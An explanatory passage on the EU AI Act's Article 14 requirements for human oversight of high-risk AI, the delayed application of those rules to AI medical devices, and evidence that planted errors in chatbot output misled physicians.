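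The European Union's AI Act also names automation bias in its rule on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*). Developers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limitations, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. The system must also allow those people to keep in mind that they may come to trust its output too much or without thinking.

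Negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to keep AI-enabled medical devices within the Act's high-risk rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The rules do not apply to these devices yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley, delayed their application. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, which include medical devices.

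Article 14 doesn't limit how often clinicians may follow wrong output or require developers to measure how often they do. Being aware of the risk of over-reliance may not be enough to prevent it, since planted errors misled even the AI-trained physicians in the ChatGPT-4o experiment.
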